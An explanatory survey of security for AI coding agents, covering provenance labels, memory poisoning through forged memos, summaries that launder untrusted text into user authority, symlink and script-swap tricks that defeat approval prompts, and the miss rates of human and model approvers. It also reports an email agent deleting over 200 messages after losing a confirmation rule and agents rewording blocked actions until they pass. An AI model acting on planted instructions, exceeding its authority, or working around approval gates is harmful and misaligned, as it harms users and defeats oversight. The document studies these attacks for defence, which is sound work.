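Suppose the agent reads a stranger's bug report and then writes a test. Flowsh labels the test untrusted. If the agent compiles it next week in a new conversation, the compiled program inherits the label, and so does any command that runs it. Flowsh passes the label on without any information about how the compiler works. The command can still work inside the project, but it needs approval to change a Git hook or send private data to a new recipient.

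With an approver who always decided correctly, Flowsh asked for approval 1.2 times per completed task on the email, calendar and software tasks, while the lax sandbox asked 6.7 times when set to ask about everything it couldn't guarantee was safe. On Terminal-Bench the figures were 0.4 and 9.7. In 39 of the 45 runs in which an attack reached the model, Flowsh's first request was about the attack, so the approver hadn't already reviewed a series of harmless requests.

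The agent's completion rate was lower than with the lax sandbox, by 7.9 percentage points on the first set of tasks and 9.7 on Terminal-Bench, partly because Flowsh ends all of a command's processes when the command finishes, so tasks that need a background server fail. Completed tasks also took 17–34% longer. With nobody to approve exceptions, the agent completed all 18 runs that used only trusted data but only 12 of the 33 that involved untrusted data.

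Flowsh doesn't control what other programs do with the agent's files. It checks labels when the agent runs a command, and it trusts the rest of the user's computer. If the developer's editor opens the untrusted test and runs it, the label has no effect. Flowsh prevents untrusted commands from changing Git hooks, but only if somebody has listed the hooks as protected. It also doesn't stop the import example, since the agent may write an untrusted import into the project's source code and the developer then installs the package outside Flowsh.

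Label creep could also affect a project's files. A user's approval allows a change but doesn't make the file trusted. After some months of bug reports and web searches, most of the files could therefore be untrusted, along with nearly every command that read them. The researchers' tasks lasted at most two sessions, which is too short to show how serious this becomes.

Researchers have done little work on this approach so far. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) sorted 39 papers by their main security mechanism and placed only one under provenance and auditing. In principle, Linux's new check could connect the two halves: an interpreter would query the kernel before running a script, and the kernel would check the script's label. But on a developer's machine, that rule would block the corrected test until somebody had reviewed it, and developers usually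 run a test before they decide whether the correction is worth reading.

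## Files an agent writes that a model later reads as instructions

The agent's note in the failing-test example takes effect only when a model reads it. No interpreter or build tool runs it, so a check on what may execute doesn't cover it.

Agents use several other kinds of stored text in this way. A project's *instruction file* describes how agents should work on that project. *Long-term memory* holds what an agent has recorded about its user and its tasks. A *skill*, often published by a stranger, describes how to do a particular kind of job. When a conversation nears the limit of what a model can read at once, the runtime has a model replace the earlier part with a summary, which is called *compaction*.

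Pirch and colleagues explain that a skill, unlike a program, generally can't be executed. The model reads it and then chooses its own tool calls, so the same skill can lead to different actions with a different model or different surrounding text. Reading all of a skill therefore may not reveal what an agent will do with it. Online marketplaces offer more than a million skills, and in February 2026 the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious ones.

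Agents are supposed to follow much of this text. *You Told Me to Do It* (2026) tested instructions planted in project documentation and found that models from four families followed them. The paper attributes this to the agents' design rather than to a bug, because agents are meant to follow project documentation.

### DEP for prompts

A language model has no equivalent of the NX bit. Developers tag each passage as, for example, the user's words or a tool's output, but the tags are part of the same stream of text as the passages they label.

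*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) examined what these tags do inside a model. The researchers wrapped identical passages in five different tags and trained probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal activity) to detect each passage's tag. Because only the tags differed, the probes couldn't rely on writing style. When injected text imitated another role, the model internally represented it as that role, whatever its tag. The cause could be the text's writing style, its position, or a statement that what follows comes from the user.

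Pirch and colleagues describe research on prompt-injection defences as an attempt to build DEP for language models, but one that is "not a robust enforcement boundary". Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, ask whether anyone could build memory protection on an NX bit that worked only with some probability. If a gate correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests, an attacker can search for wording that falls in the other 1%. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* goes further and conjectures that persistent attackers will always defeat a separation made by the model itself. This conjecture rests on the record of past defences, and nobody has proved it.

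The comparison with DEP has limits, because agents often need to follow instructions they find while working. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent summarising a reported bug, which reads that the bug depends on another and summarises both. They argue that this differs from a harmful injection in where the text came from and how much it changes the task.

Even a perfect DEP for prompts would not stop the data injections that Choi and colleagues demonstrated, since those contain no instruction to block.

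### The case for training

Developers train models to give text from tools less authority than the user's words, an ordering called the *instruction hierarchy*. *IH-Challenge* (2026) is a dataset for this training. Unlike most gates, training can help with any task without anyone having to write a policy first.

Models have become better at resisting prompt injection. On a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, a strong attack on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Anthropic later reported far lower rates for Opus 4.7, though the two tests may not be comparable. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5.1, a newer model, as its most robust yet on an external injection benchmark.

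But attackers can adapt. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested DeepSeek-v4-Pro with a filter that screens incoming text. The filter stopped all the standard attacks, but the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. Adaptive attacks succeeded 8.2% of the time despite the filter, a higher rate than standard attacks reached with no filter.

Training makes a model harder to attack, but a low failure rate offers less protection when the planted text is stored. Unlike a web page, which has to mislead the model while the agent is reading it, a planted memory may enter the prompt again in every later session and could mislead the model in any of them.

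### Storing a rule and acting on it

In one early case, text from an untrusted source entered the memory of ChatGPT's Mac app, and the app then sent the user's later conversations to an attacker.

Such an attack has two stages: the model stores the planted rule, then later acts on it. Leong (2026) measured these stages separately in *Injection-Execution Dissociation*. In the first session, a user asks the agent to look up the organisation's compliance rules and save them. The documents include a forged memo that requires agents to forward all outgoing email to an outside address. After two unrelated sessions, the user starts a fourth and asks the agent to review its stored policies and draft a status email. The runtime clears the conversation between sessions but keeps the memory.

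All these figures come from the latest version of the paper, which replaces earlier results distorted by a software bug. The memory tool had been storing only the planted rule's name and discarding the rule itself. The number of runs in which GPT-5.1 sent anything to the attacker rose from zero out of ten with the bug to all ten without it. Leong therefore repeated the tests on all 29 hosted models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026.

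Seven of the 29 sent email to the attacker in at least nine of ten runs, and eleven more did so in some runs. Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models mostly didn't store the rule. With three of them, the attacker's address appeared in memory only as part of a security warning.

GPT-5.4 had the attacker's address in its memory in all 40 runs but sent no email to anyone, because the user had asked only for a draft and had supplied no news to report. When Leong supplied the content and asked the agent to send the email, it followed the stored rule and included the attacker in all 20 runs. A test that stops at the first harmless session can therefore make a model look safer than it is.

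Leong also tried six defences on nine open-weight models that had stored and followed the rule in an initial test. Two filters checked only the user's message, which didn't contain the memo. Two others checked the retrieved documents and let the memo through every time, although three leading models flagged it when Leong asked them to judge it. Extra security rules in the prompt helped none of the models whose original results Leong could reproduce.

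Blocking a memory is not enough to stop an attack if the agent can still find the document the memory came from. Removing the tool that recalls memories stopped the attack in eight of the nine models. But three models on another hosting service went back to the forged memo and sent email to the attacker in 32.5% to 97.5% of runs.

The tools were simulated, and the user explicitly asked the agent to save any rules it found, so these rates don't predict how often real attacks succeed.

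### How a note loses its origin

Agents often condense their notes to save space. In an example from *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a web page contains the text "resume workflow PM-A011 for future monitor setup". The condensed memory records this as the user's own workflow. It contains no suspicious wording for a filter to catch, and it no longer shows that the workflow came from a web page.

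Xu and colleagues tested small open-weight models without telling them to keep track of sources. On tasks from AgentDojo, text from outside sources looked like the user's history or an approved procedure in at least 95.8% of the condensed memories.

Their repair is a rule that condensing a text can't raise its authority. If a claim *q* in a memory rests on sources *o*₁ to *o*ₙ, then

authority(*q*) ≤ min(authority(*o*₁), …, authority(*o*ₙ))

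unless the user has confirmed that particular use. The runtime keeps each memory's origin in a separate record that the model can't edit, and the gate reads only that record. Writing "confirmed by the user" in the memory therefore has no effect. Outside text may still inform the agent's reading, but it can't by itself authorise a purchase, a message or a change of password.

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) addresses two further ways a text can gain authority. A trusted tool might repeat it, or several untrusted notes might appear to confirm one another. Under the paper's rule, a tool's output is untrusted if its input was, and only independent trusted sources count as confirmation.

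### Labels shown and labels enforced

A runtime could show these labels to the model and let it decide what to do, or enforce them itself. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) compared the two approaches on six models in a simulated office job lasting 60 sessions. Each model encountered 150 planted items, such as a false bank account for a supplier.

When the runtime enforced the labels, it never merged trusted and untrusted notes, and no untrusted note could start an action. If a request needed an untrusted value, the user saw the value and its source and could approve it. The simulated user wrongly approved one planted value in ten.

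| Model | Successful attacks, no defence | Successful attacks, labels shown | Successful attacks, labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

Showing the labels was almost enough for four of the six models, which supports the case for training. When trusted and untrusted notes were both in view, all six models chose the trusted one if they used a note at all. The failures came when only untrusted notes were available. Llama acted on them almost every time, and GPT-6.1 Terra about two-thirds of the time. As Motwani points out, an update can change how a model treats labels, so a developer can't count on its good behaviour lasting.

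With no attacker present, every model completed 86% of requests correctly without involving the user under enforcement, compared with 89–100% without a defence. The drop came from legitimate facts from outside, such as a supplier's real account number. Each fact required one exchange with the user, after which the runtime treated it as the user's own statement. The number of exchanges therefore depends on how many outside facts an agent needs rather than on the number of requests.

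The careful models involved the user more often when labels were shown but not enforced. Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku completed only 70–75% of requests without doing so. They asked again after the user had answered because the runtime merged the answers with untrusted notes on the same subject, and the result counted as untrusted.

The planted texts were simple and didn't adapt to the defence. The simulated user always knew the right answer when the agent asked, but a real user might look it up in the attacker's email.

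### Summaries that pass for the user's words

Compaction can lose a restriction as well as a source. In February 2026, without any attack, an email agent lost its owner's instruction to confirm before acting when the runtime condensed its conversation. The agent deleted more than 200 messages it was only supposed to review, according to *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026).

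A summary can also mislead the gate. In Progent, for example, a model reads the user's request before any tool runs and writes a policy listing the permitted tools and arguments. Ordinary software then enforces that policy. This relies on the request being in the user's own words. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex. Every time, the product inserted the model's summary as a user message, which is where a gate like Progent looks for the request.

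In one of their tests, the user gives the agent a landlord's account number and asks what a notice says. An attacker has written the notice, which lists a different account as plain information. After compaction, the user asks the agent to pay this month's rent.

Progent's policy never allowed a payment to the attacker's account when Progent worked from the user's own words. When it worked from the summary, one model wrote policies that allowed the payment in 91% of cases, and a stronger model did so in 59%. An agent using GPT-5.4-mini then made the transfer in 33 of 80 runs. The summary correctly recorded both accounts and Progent enforced the policy it had, so nothing had malfunctioned.

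A better summary would help only partly. Leading models flagged injected instructions in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's details, but they mostly left false data unmarked. Fei and colleagues prove that this problem has no solution in the text alone. Let *p*_L be the probability that a gate accepts a value from a legitimate record, and *p*_A the probability that it accepts one from a forgery. If the gate sees only text, then

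*p*_L − *p*_A ≤ TV(*P*_L, *P*_A)

*P*_L and *P*_A are the probability distributions of the text the gate receives in the two cases. TV is the distance between them, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. If a forged notice looks exactly like a real one, the gate must accept both equally often. No prompt or stronger model can change this, because the gate can't tell from the text who wrote it. The result is firmer than the conjecture about persistent attackers, but it mainly limits the detection of false data, because an injected instruction usually has no legitimate counterpart that looks the same.

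### Counting only the user's words

Fei and colleagues fix this by giving the agent and the gate different inputs. The agent reads the summary, but the gate derives its policy only from the user's messages and those from any tools the developer has chosen to trust. Software attaches a cryptographic tag to each of these messages when it arrives and carries the message through compaction unchanged. The gate then checks that every message is genuine, in order and present, so an attacker can't replay an old payment request or drop a later cancellation. If a check fails, the policy permits nothing.

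They tested this on 40 AgentDojo sessions under attack. With the summary in the user's place and no gate, 7 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 9 tasks. With the gate, no attack succeeded while the agent read the summary, and it completed 13 tasks, or 19 if the runtime presented the summary as a tool result. When the agent also worked only from the user's words, it completed 26 tasks, compared with 27 without compaction. One attack succeeded in that setup, but it also succeeded without compaction.

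The gate can't protect a value that the user lets a document supply. If the user says to pay whatever account the notice gives, the gate again has to judge the notice by its text. The researchers also tested the gate on replayed sessions rather than inside a commercial product.

OpenAI made a simpler change to Codex in October 2026, so that its reviewer attributes summaries to the assistant instead of the user. Fei and colleagues built their own version of this filter, which worked as well as their gate within a single process but accepted old or misplaced messages that came back through a file the agent could write to.

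Instruction files have the same weakness. If an agent can edit its project's instruction file, the next session may load the edited text as a user message. Claude Code's judging model also reads the project's standing instructions, so a planted line that nobody noticed could influence both the agent and the model that judges it. Under the same principle, an agent could suggest a standing instruction, but only the user could put it into force.

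### Agents that never see the data

*Execute-Only Agents* (Tiwari and Williams, 2026) proposes keeping untrusted data away from language models altogether. The model reads the user's request and descriptions of the tools, then writes a script, which it can test on invented data. An isolated sandbox runs the finished script on the real data, and none of the output returns to the model. CaMeL's planner works similarly, but CaMeL also uses a quarantined model that reads the data.

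Tiwari and Williams sorted AgentDojo's 97 tasks by hand. They judged that 20, such as showing the user their unread emails, need only the tool descriptions. Another 56 require the script to guess how some text is laid out, for example to find a date in an email. The remaining 21 need a model to read the data, usually to summarise it or follow instructions in it. By this count, an execute-only agent could do the first two groups, or 78% of the tasks.

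They had not yet run the system, and the estimate may be optimistic. More than half of the tasks require a script to handle text that its author has never seen. CaMeL has a quarantined model to interpret such text, but it completed well under half of the same tasks when Hempel and colleagues tested it. Its policies may have blocked some of the others.

A coding agent would lose more, because it has to read the error message and the source code to repair the failing test, and a stranger may have written part of either. An execute-only agent could run the test but couldn't find out why it failed, so it couldn't repair the code or write anything useful in its note for the next session.

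## Approvals that do not match what runs

A gate can apply a good policy to trustworthy information and still approve the wrong action if the action it examines isn't the one that takes effect. A file may change after the check, or its name may resolve to a different file from the one the reviewer meant. The runtime may also reuse an old approval for a new action.

Programmers call the gap between checking something and acting on it *time-of-check to time-of-use*. For example, a program might check that a file is safe and then open it by name after somebody has replaced it. The mail program in one version of Unix had a flaw like this in the early 1990s, and Docker, a popular system for running containers, had one in 2019.

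W^X leaves little room for this kind of delay, because the processor checks a page's permissions as it fetches each instruction. But those permissions are attached to an address rather than to the memory it refers to.

### One piece of memory under two addresses

Two addresses can lead to the same physical memory. If one is writable and the other executable, a program can write code through the first and run it through the second. Neither address is ever writable and executable at once, so the weak rule holds, although the memory itself is effectively both. Rutland and Salaün debated what W^X covers in a Linux kernel discussion, *Implement Trampoline File Descriptor* (2020). Rutland described the contemporary rule as applying to each "virtual alias", meaning each address.

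JIT compilers use this arrangement on purpose. Chisnall (2012), in *mmap and vm_protect on ARM+Apple systems*, recommended it for every platform and argued that it preserves the purpose of W^X because an attacker has to find two addresses instead of one. A developer on Mozilla's bug tracker said the extra work rested only on "wishful thinking", since someone able to write code through one address could probably get the program to run it through the other.

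NetBSD, a free Unix-like system, forbids memory that is writable and executable at the same address but offers double mapping as a way around the rule (krytarowski, 2017, *Implement AllocateRWX and ReleaseRWX for NetBSD*). A program must declare its intention when it first requests the memory, much as PaX's author had proposed in 2003. Edge's separate JIT process was a stronger version of the idea because the process that ran the code had no writable address for it.

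### Six assistants and a hidden target

Files can have two names as well. A *symbolic link* is a folder entry that points to another file, possibly in a different place. A program that writes to the link changes the file it points to.

In July 2026, *GhostApproval*, a report by the security firm Wiz, found that six coding assistants mishandled such links. Wiz's researchers prepared a project containing what looked like an ordinary settings file but was a link to a sensitive file outside the project, such as the one that determines who may log in to the machine remotely. When a user asked for help setting up the project, the assistant followed the project's written instructions to edit the settings file, which changed the sensitive file instead.

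| Assistant | What the user saw | Maker's response by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A prompt with the link's name | Rejected the report, though newer versions show a warning |
| Cursor | A proposed edit with the link's name | Fixed it |
| Google Antigravity | A prompt with the link's name | Fixed it |
| Amazon Q Developer | An undo button, after the write | Fixed it |
| Windsurf | Buttons to accept or reject, after the write | Acknowledged the report |
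| Augment | Nothing | Acknowledged the report |

The table covers three faults. In Claude Code, Cursor and Antigravity, the user decided before the write, but based on a misleading name. Amazon Q and Windsurf wrote before the user decided, so even an accurate prompt would have come too late. Augment had no approval step for these writes, and it also followed links when reading, so it could show the contents of a private file in the chat.

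In several of the products, the model had worked out where the link led. Claude Code's reasoning included the real target, but its approval prompt mentioned only an edit to the settings file.

### Who is responsible for a misleading prompt?

Anthropic told Wiz that the scenario was outside its threat model, the set of attacks a product is meant to withstand. The user had told Claude Code to trust a folder containing a malicious link and had then approved the edit. On this view, the mistake was the user's, because they could have refused at either step.

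Wiz replied that consent requires accurate information. A user who sees the name of a harmless file can't meaningfully decide whether to allow a write to a different one. Wiz did not claim to have settled whether a tool should protect people from deceptive projects, but noted that Google, Amazon and Cursor had all treated the behaviour as a vulnerability.

Wiz has the better case about the prompt. Claude Code asked about individual edits even after the user had trusted the folder, which implies that this trust did not cover every later action. The user could therefore reasonably expect the prompt to name the file that would change. Anthropic's argument is stronger as a warning that a better prompt offers limited protection, since a malicious project that the user trusts can also run code through its tests and build settings, without any link.

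Anthropic had treated a related problem as a vulnerability the year before. OSV's *Claude Code* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes how Claude Code could reach a file through a link even after the user had forbidden access to that file. Anthropic fixed this in version 1.0.120. The user in that case had explicitly refused access, whereas the user in Wiz's test had said yes.

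The companies also disagree about when Claude Code began warning about links. Anthropic told Wiz that the warning shipped in version 2.1.32 on February 5, 2026, nine days before Wiz's report. But Wiz lists the later version 2.1.42 as affected and mentions the warning only for version 2.1.173 and later. Claude Code now resolves links and warns before writing to sensitive files, so the dispute is mostly about principle.

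### A script that changes after approval

OpenClaw had a time-of-check to time-of-use vulnerability. GitLab's *GHSA-8g75-q649-6pv6* (2026) describes how someone could get approval to run a script, rewrite the script, and then run the new version under the old approval. This worked because the approval covered only the command's text, which stayed the same.

The repair took more than one attempt. On March 7, 2026, OpenClaw's developers tied approvals to the contents of shell scripts and of scripts for a few other interpreters. The next day they found that they had missed two interpreters, which they added on March 9. OSV's *OpenClaw* records the same flaw for other programs that run scripts. A list of interpreters has the same weakness as the lists of protected files described earlier.

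The program a command runs can also change while the command's text and script stay the same. When a command names a program without giving its location, the operating system searches a series of folders for it. GitLab's *GHSA-q399-23r3-hfx4* (2026) reports that OpenClaw approved such names without recording which program they led to, so a change in the search could make a different program run after approval.

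OpenClaw's checking code also had this weakness. Before running a script, it confirmed that the file was inside the workspace, then opened it by name to analyse it. According to GitLab's *GHSA-gj9q-8w99-mp8j* (2026), someone with access to the machine could swap the file between these two steps, so that OpenClaw analysed a file that had never passed the workspace check.

### Old approvals for new actions

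PraisonAI, a toolkit for building agents, stored approvals by tool name and ignored the arguments, according to the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-56074 Detail*. Once a user had approved one harmless shell command, later shell commands needed no approval, including ones that sent out passwords. Version 1.5.128 was supposed to fix this, but in July 2026 INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, published *CVE-2026-60087*, a notice about the same fault in versions before 1.6.78, with file writing as its example.

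Cursor made a similar mistake with settings. Once a user approved a project's configuration for an outside tool, Cursor kept trusting it even after someone changed it. Any colleague with access to the configuration file could therefore replace an approved tool with something else. Check Point Research reported the flaw on July 16, 2025, and Cursor issued a fix within two weeks.

Users often choose to reuse approvals. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code's users had at some point turned off permission prompts or told it not to ask again about some shell command, according to Anthropic's August 2026 announcement of auto mode as the default. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about such decisions. They advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because a person may keep approving out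 of fatigue. An approval also depends on the task and setting, so agreeing to delete files in a test folder is little evidence of what the same person would want on a live server.

### Five advisories in October 2026

Between October 13 and 16, 2026, five security advisories appeared for coding agents and a toolkit for building them. Cornelißen (2026), in *Coding-Agenten*, describes all five as cases where the agent checks something other than what finally runs. That description fits two of the cases exactly and the other three more loosely.

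The two close matches are Mistral Vibe and Roo Code. Both checked commands against an allowlist, but parsed some commands differently from the shell that would run them. The approval code detected only a harmless command in text that the shell parsed as two commands. The text did not change between the check and the run, so timing was not the cause. Shacham's attacks exploited a similar ambiguity in x86 instructions.

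JetBrains' Junie and Z.ai's ZCode could each start tool servers listed in a stranger's project without first checking that the user agreed. In ZCode, opening the project was enough to start them.

The fifth advisory concerned Anthropic's toolkit for building agents in Python. The toolkit passed the identifier of a saved session to Claude Code without checking it, and Claude Code could treat a specially written identifier as an option that started another program. This bypassed the toolkit's permissions, but only in applications that accepted session identifiers from outsiders.

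Fixes were available for Vibe, Junie and the Python toolkit. The Vibe fix came out on September 12 and the toolkit fix on July 17, both well before the advisories, so people who updated regularly were already safe. It was unclear whether newer versions of ZCode were fixed. Roo Code still works, but its developers abandoned it in May, so its users will never get a fix.

Claude Code normally asks for approval before using tool servers that come with a project. But Cornelißen points out that it can't ask during unattended runs or in sessions started through the toolkit, and loads the servers anyway.

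### Tying an approval to what it covers

The rule from earlier was that an action *a* may run in a state *s* only if the policy allows that combination. With a delay between the two, the gate checks *a* in state *s*₁ and the runtime applies it in state *s*₂. The approval still makes sense if nothing relevant has changed. If *D*(*a*) is everything that affects what *a* does, including files, programs and settings, the condition is

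*s*₁(*x*) = *s*₂(*x*) for every *x* in *D*(*a*)

A *content-bound approval* enforces part of this. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* explains that when somebody approves a command, the product now stores the exact arguments, the folder the command will run in and, where it applies, the program's location. For a script, it also tries to record the file's contents. It then runs the stored version of the command, but refuses to run it if the script has changed.

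OpenClaw describes its file check as best-effort. It covers one file, and if OpenClaw can't identify exactly one, it won't run the command on the basis of an approval. Refusing is the safe choice, but when OpenClaw does identify one file, that file may be a small part of *D*(*a*). In the failing-test example, the test's result also depends on the source code, the build setting and every library the program loads. An attacker could change any of those without touching the approved test file.

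Recording all of them would be more secure, but a coding agent edits the source and reruns the test many times, and each edit would cancel the approval. Content-bound approval therefore works well for things that rarely change, such as a release script or the configuration of an outside tool, but poorly for the code an agent is working on. For that code, a sandbox that limits what any version can do seems more practical.

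Cursor's fix for outside tools takes this strict approach. Check Point Research found that adding a single space to a configuration now triggers a new approval prompt. Cursor therefore doesn't need to determine which changes matter, but users see some unnecessary prompts.

Wiz recommends finding a link's real target before showing the approval prompt, and warning clearly if the target is outside the workspace. The link could still change after the user answers, so the runtime has to write to the file it showed the user instead of looking up the name again.

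Wiz also wants assistants to write nothing before approval. An undo button has the same limit as YoloFS's snapshots. With a list of login keys, a few seconds could be enough to cause the harm.

None of this helps if the gate and the shell parse the same command differently. A runtime could avoid that by starting the program directly with the arguments the gate checked, without a shell parsing the text again. Websites protect their databases in much the same way, by sending user input separately from the query. But agents rely on the shell to combine programs, so a gate that rejected every combination would block a lot of ordinary work.

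### How closely people look

An accurate prompt is useful only if the reviewer reads it and recognises the danger. For *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026, asking how often they approved seven types of action without close review. Sixty-four percent answered "often" or "very often" for at least one type. The share for each type ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services.

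Of the people who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often waved through at least one type of action, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. The figure was 70% among people who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43% among those who hadn't. The gap remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents.

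The survey relies on self-reported habits and can't establish causation, and skipping a close review can be sensible when an action is familiar and harmless. Still, the results weaken the idea that a careful programmer will automatically be a careful approver. Approving an action interrupts the work and requires predicting what the action will do, whereas a code reviewer can see the finished changes.

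People who inspected *diffs*, which show a file's changed lines beside the old ones, were, however, less likely to approve four of the seven types, including destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that agents should preview an action's effects in a similar way, but they did not test this.

Claude Code's records also suggest that people pay more attention to some requests than others. Users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, according to Anthropic's announcement. Most of those approvals could be correct, since most commands are routine. To find out, Anthropic had to measure what people did when a command was dangerous.

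One experiment used 1,053 paid testers, who knew it only as a coding study. Partway through, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing harmful. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among people who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

The testers worked in an artificial environment and had nothing of their own to lose, so developers may do better on a project they care about. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these prompts with auto mode. But the result agrees with an independent experiment by Yan, which Salerno and colleagues describe. Yan had 113 people supervise a simulated day of an agent's actions, and most of the actions that exceeded the agent's authority went ahead because a person explicitly approved them.

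### How well models do as approvers

Auto mode's judging model blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). Its performance stayed the same in long sessions, since repeated reviews don't fatigue a model.

In an earlier Anthropic test, the judging model missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond what its user wanted. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send out private data, and it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff.

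The judging model works in two stages. A quick filter blocks when in doubt, and a slower stage reconsiders whatever the filter flags by reasoning about the case. The filter alone missed only 6.6% of the 52 cases, but it would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Anthropic accepted more missed dangers to get far fewer interruptions.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety firm, then tested auto mode by inserting artificial dangers into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the judging model, its miss rate across all of these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a set that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed.

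Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a much worse figure from a stress test on 128 server-management situations, chosen because the right answer was unclear. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. Many of them were file edits inside the project, which auto mode allows without consulting the judging model, so the test measured which actions the gate checks as well as how well it judges them.

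Tests with planted instructions can overstate how much the gate prevents. The testing firm Trajectory Labs ran 72 such scenarios ten times each, and none of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But with approvals switched off, only 0.09% succeeded on average, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. The test is more informative about OpenAI's reviewer, because attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. OpenAI has since released a new version of the reviewer.

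### One miss in a hundred

Suppose a reviewer catches 99% of harmful proposals, far better than the people or the model in Anthropic's experiment, and an agent makes 100 such proposals. If each decision is independent of the others, the chance of catching all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If a reviewer catches 89% of harmful proposals, the chance that at least one out of ten gets through is 69%. To keep that chance down to 1% over 100 harmful proposals, a reviewer would have to catch about 99.99% of them. An agent that rarely goes wrong might take months to produce that many, but an attacker who can keep trying might need only an afternoon.

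The calculation depends heavily on the reviewer's errors being independent. A reviewer who catches 99% on average could have anywhere from a 1% to a 100% chance of missing at least one proposal in a batch of 100, depending on how the errors are distributed. The chance is 1% if the reviewer misses a whole batch one time in a hundred and otherwise catches everything, and 100% if every batch contains exactly one miss.

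Real errors probably cluster. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judging model had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. A user might have asked to "clean up" some work without meaning to erase its history. A model that misreads one such request is likely to misread similar ones. Clustering makes a record with no errors more likely, but one failure may also let through several harmful actions. People's errors are connected too, because each prompt they answer seems to leave them less attentive to the next.

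The 99% is also an average, so it doesn't hold against an attacker who searches for the exceptions. An agent just trying to finish its job can find one by accident if it rewords a blocked action until something passes. Claude Code limits this by returning to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. The person approving may be more alert after a run of blocks than after fifty routine prompts.

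A second reviewer helps less if both reviewers find the same cases hard. Anthropic's experiment allows a rough check of this, because the testers and auto mode judged the same commands. The testers refused 137 of the 937 dangerous commands that auto mode blocked (15%), but only 6 of the 116 that it allowed (5%). Requiring both to approve would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% with auto mode alone to 89.6%.
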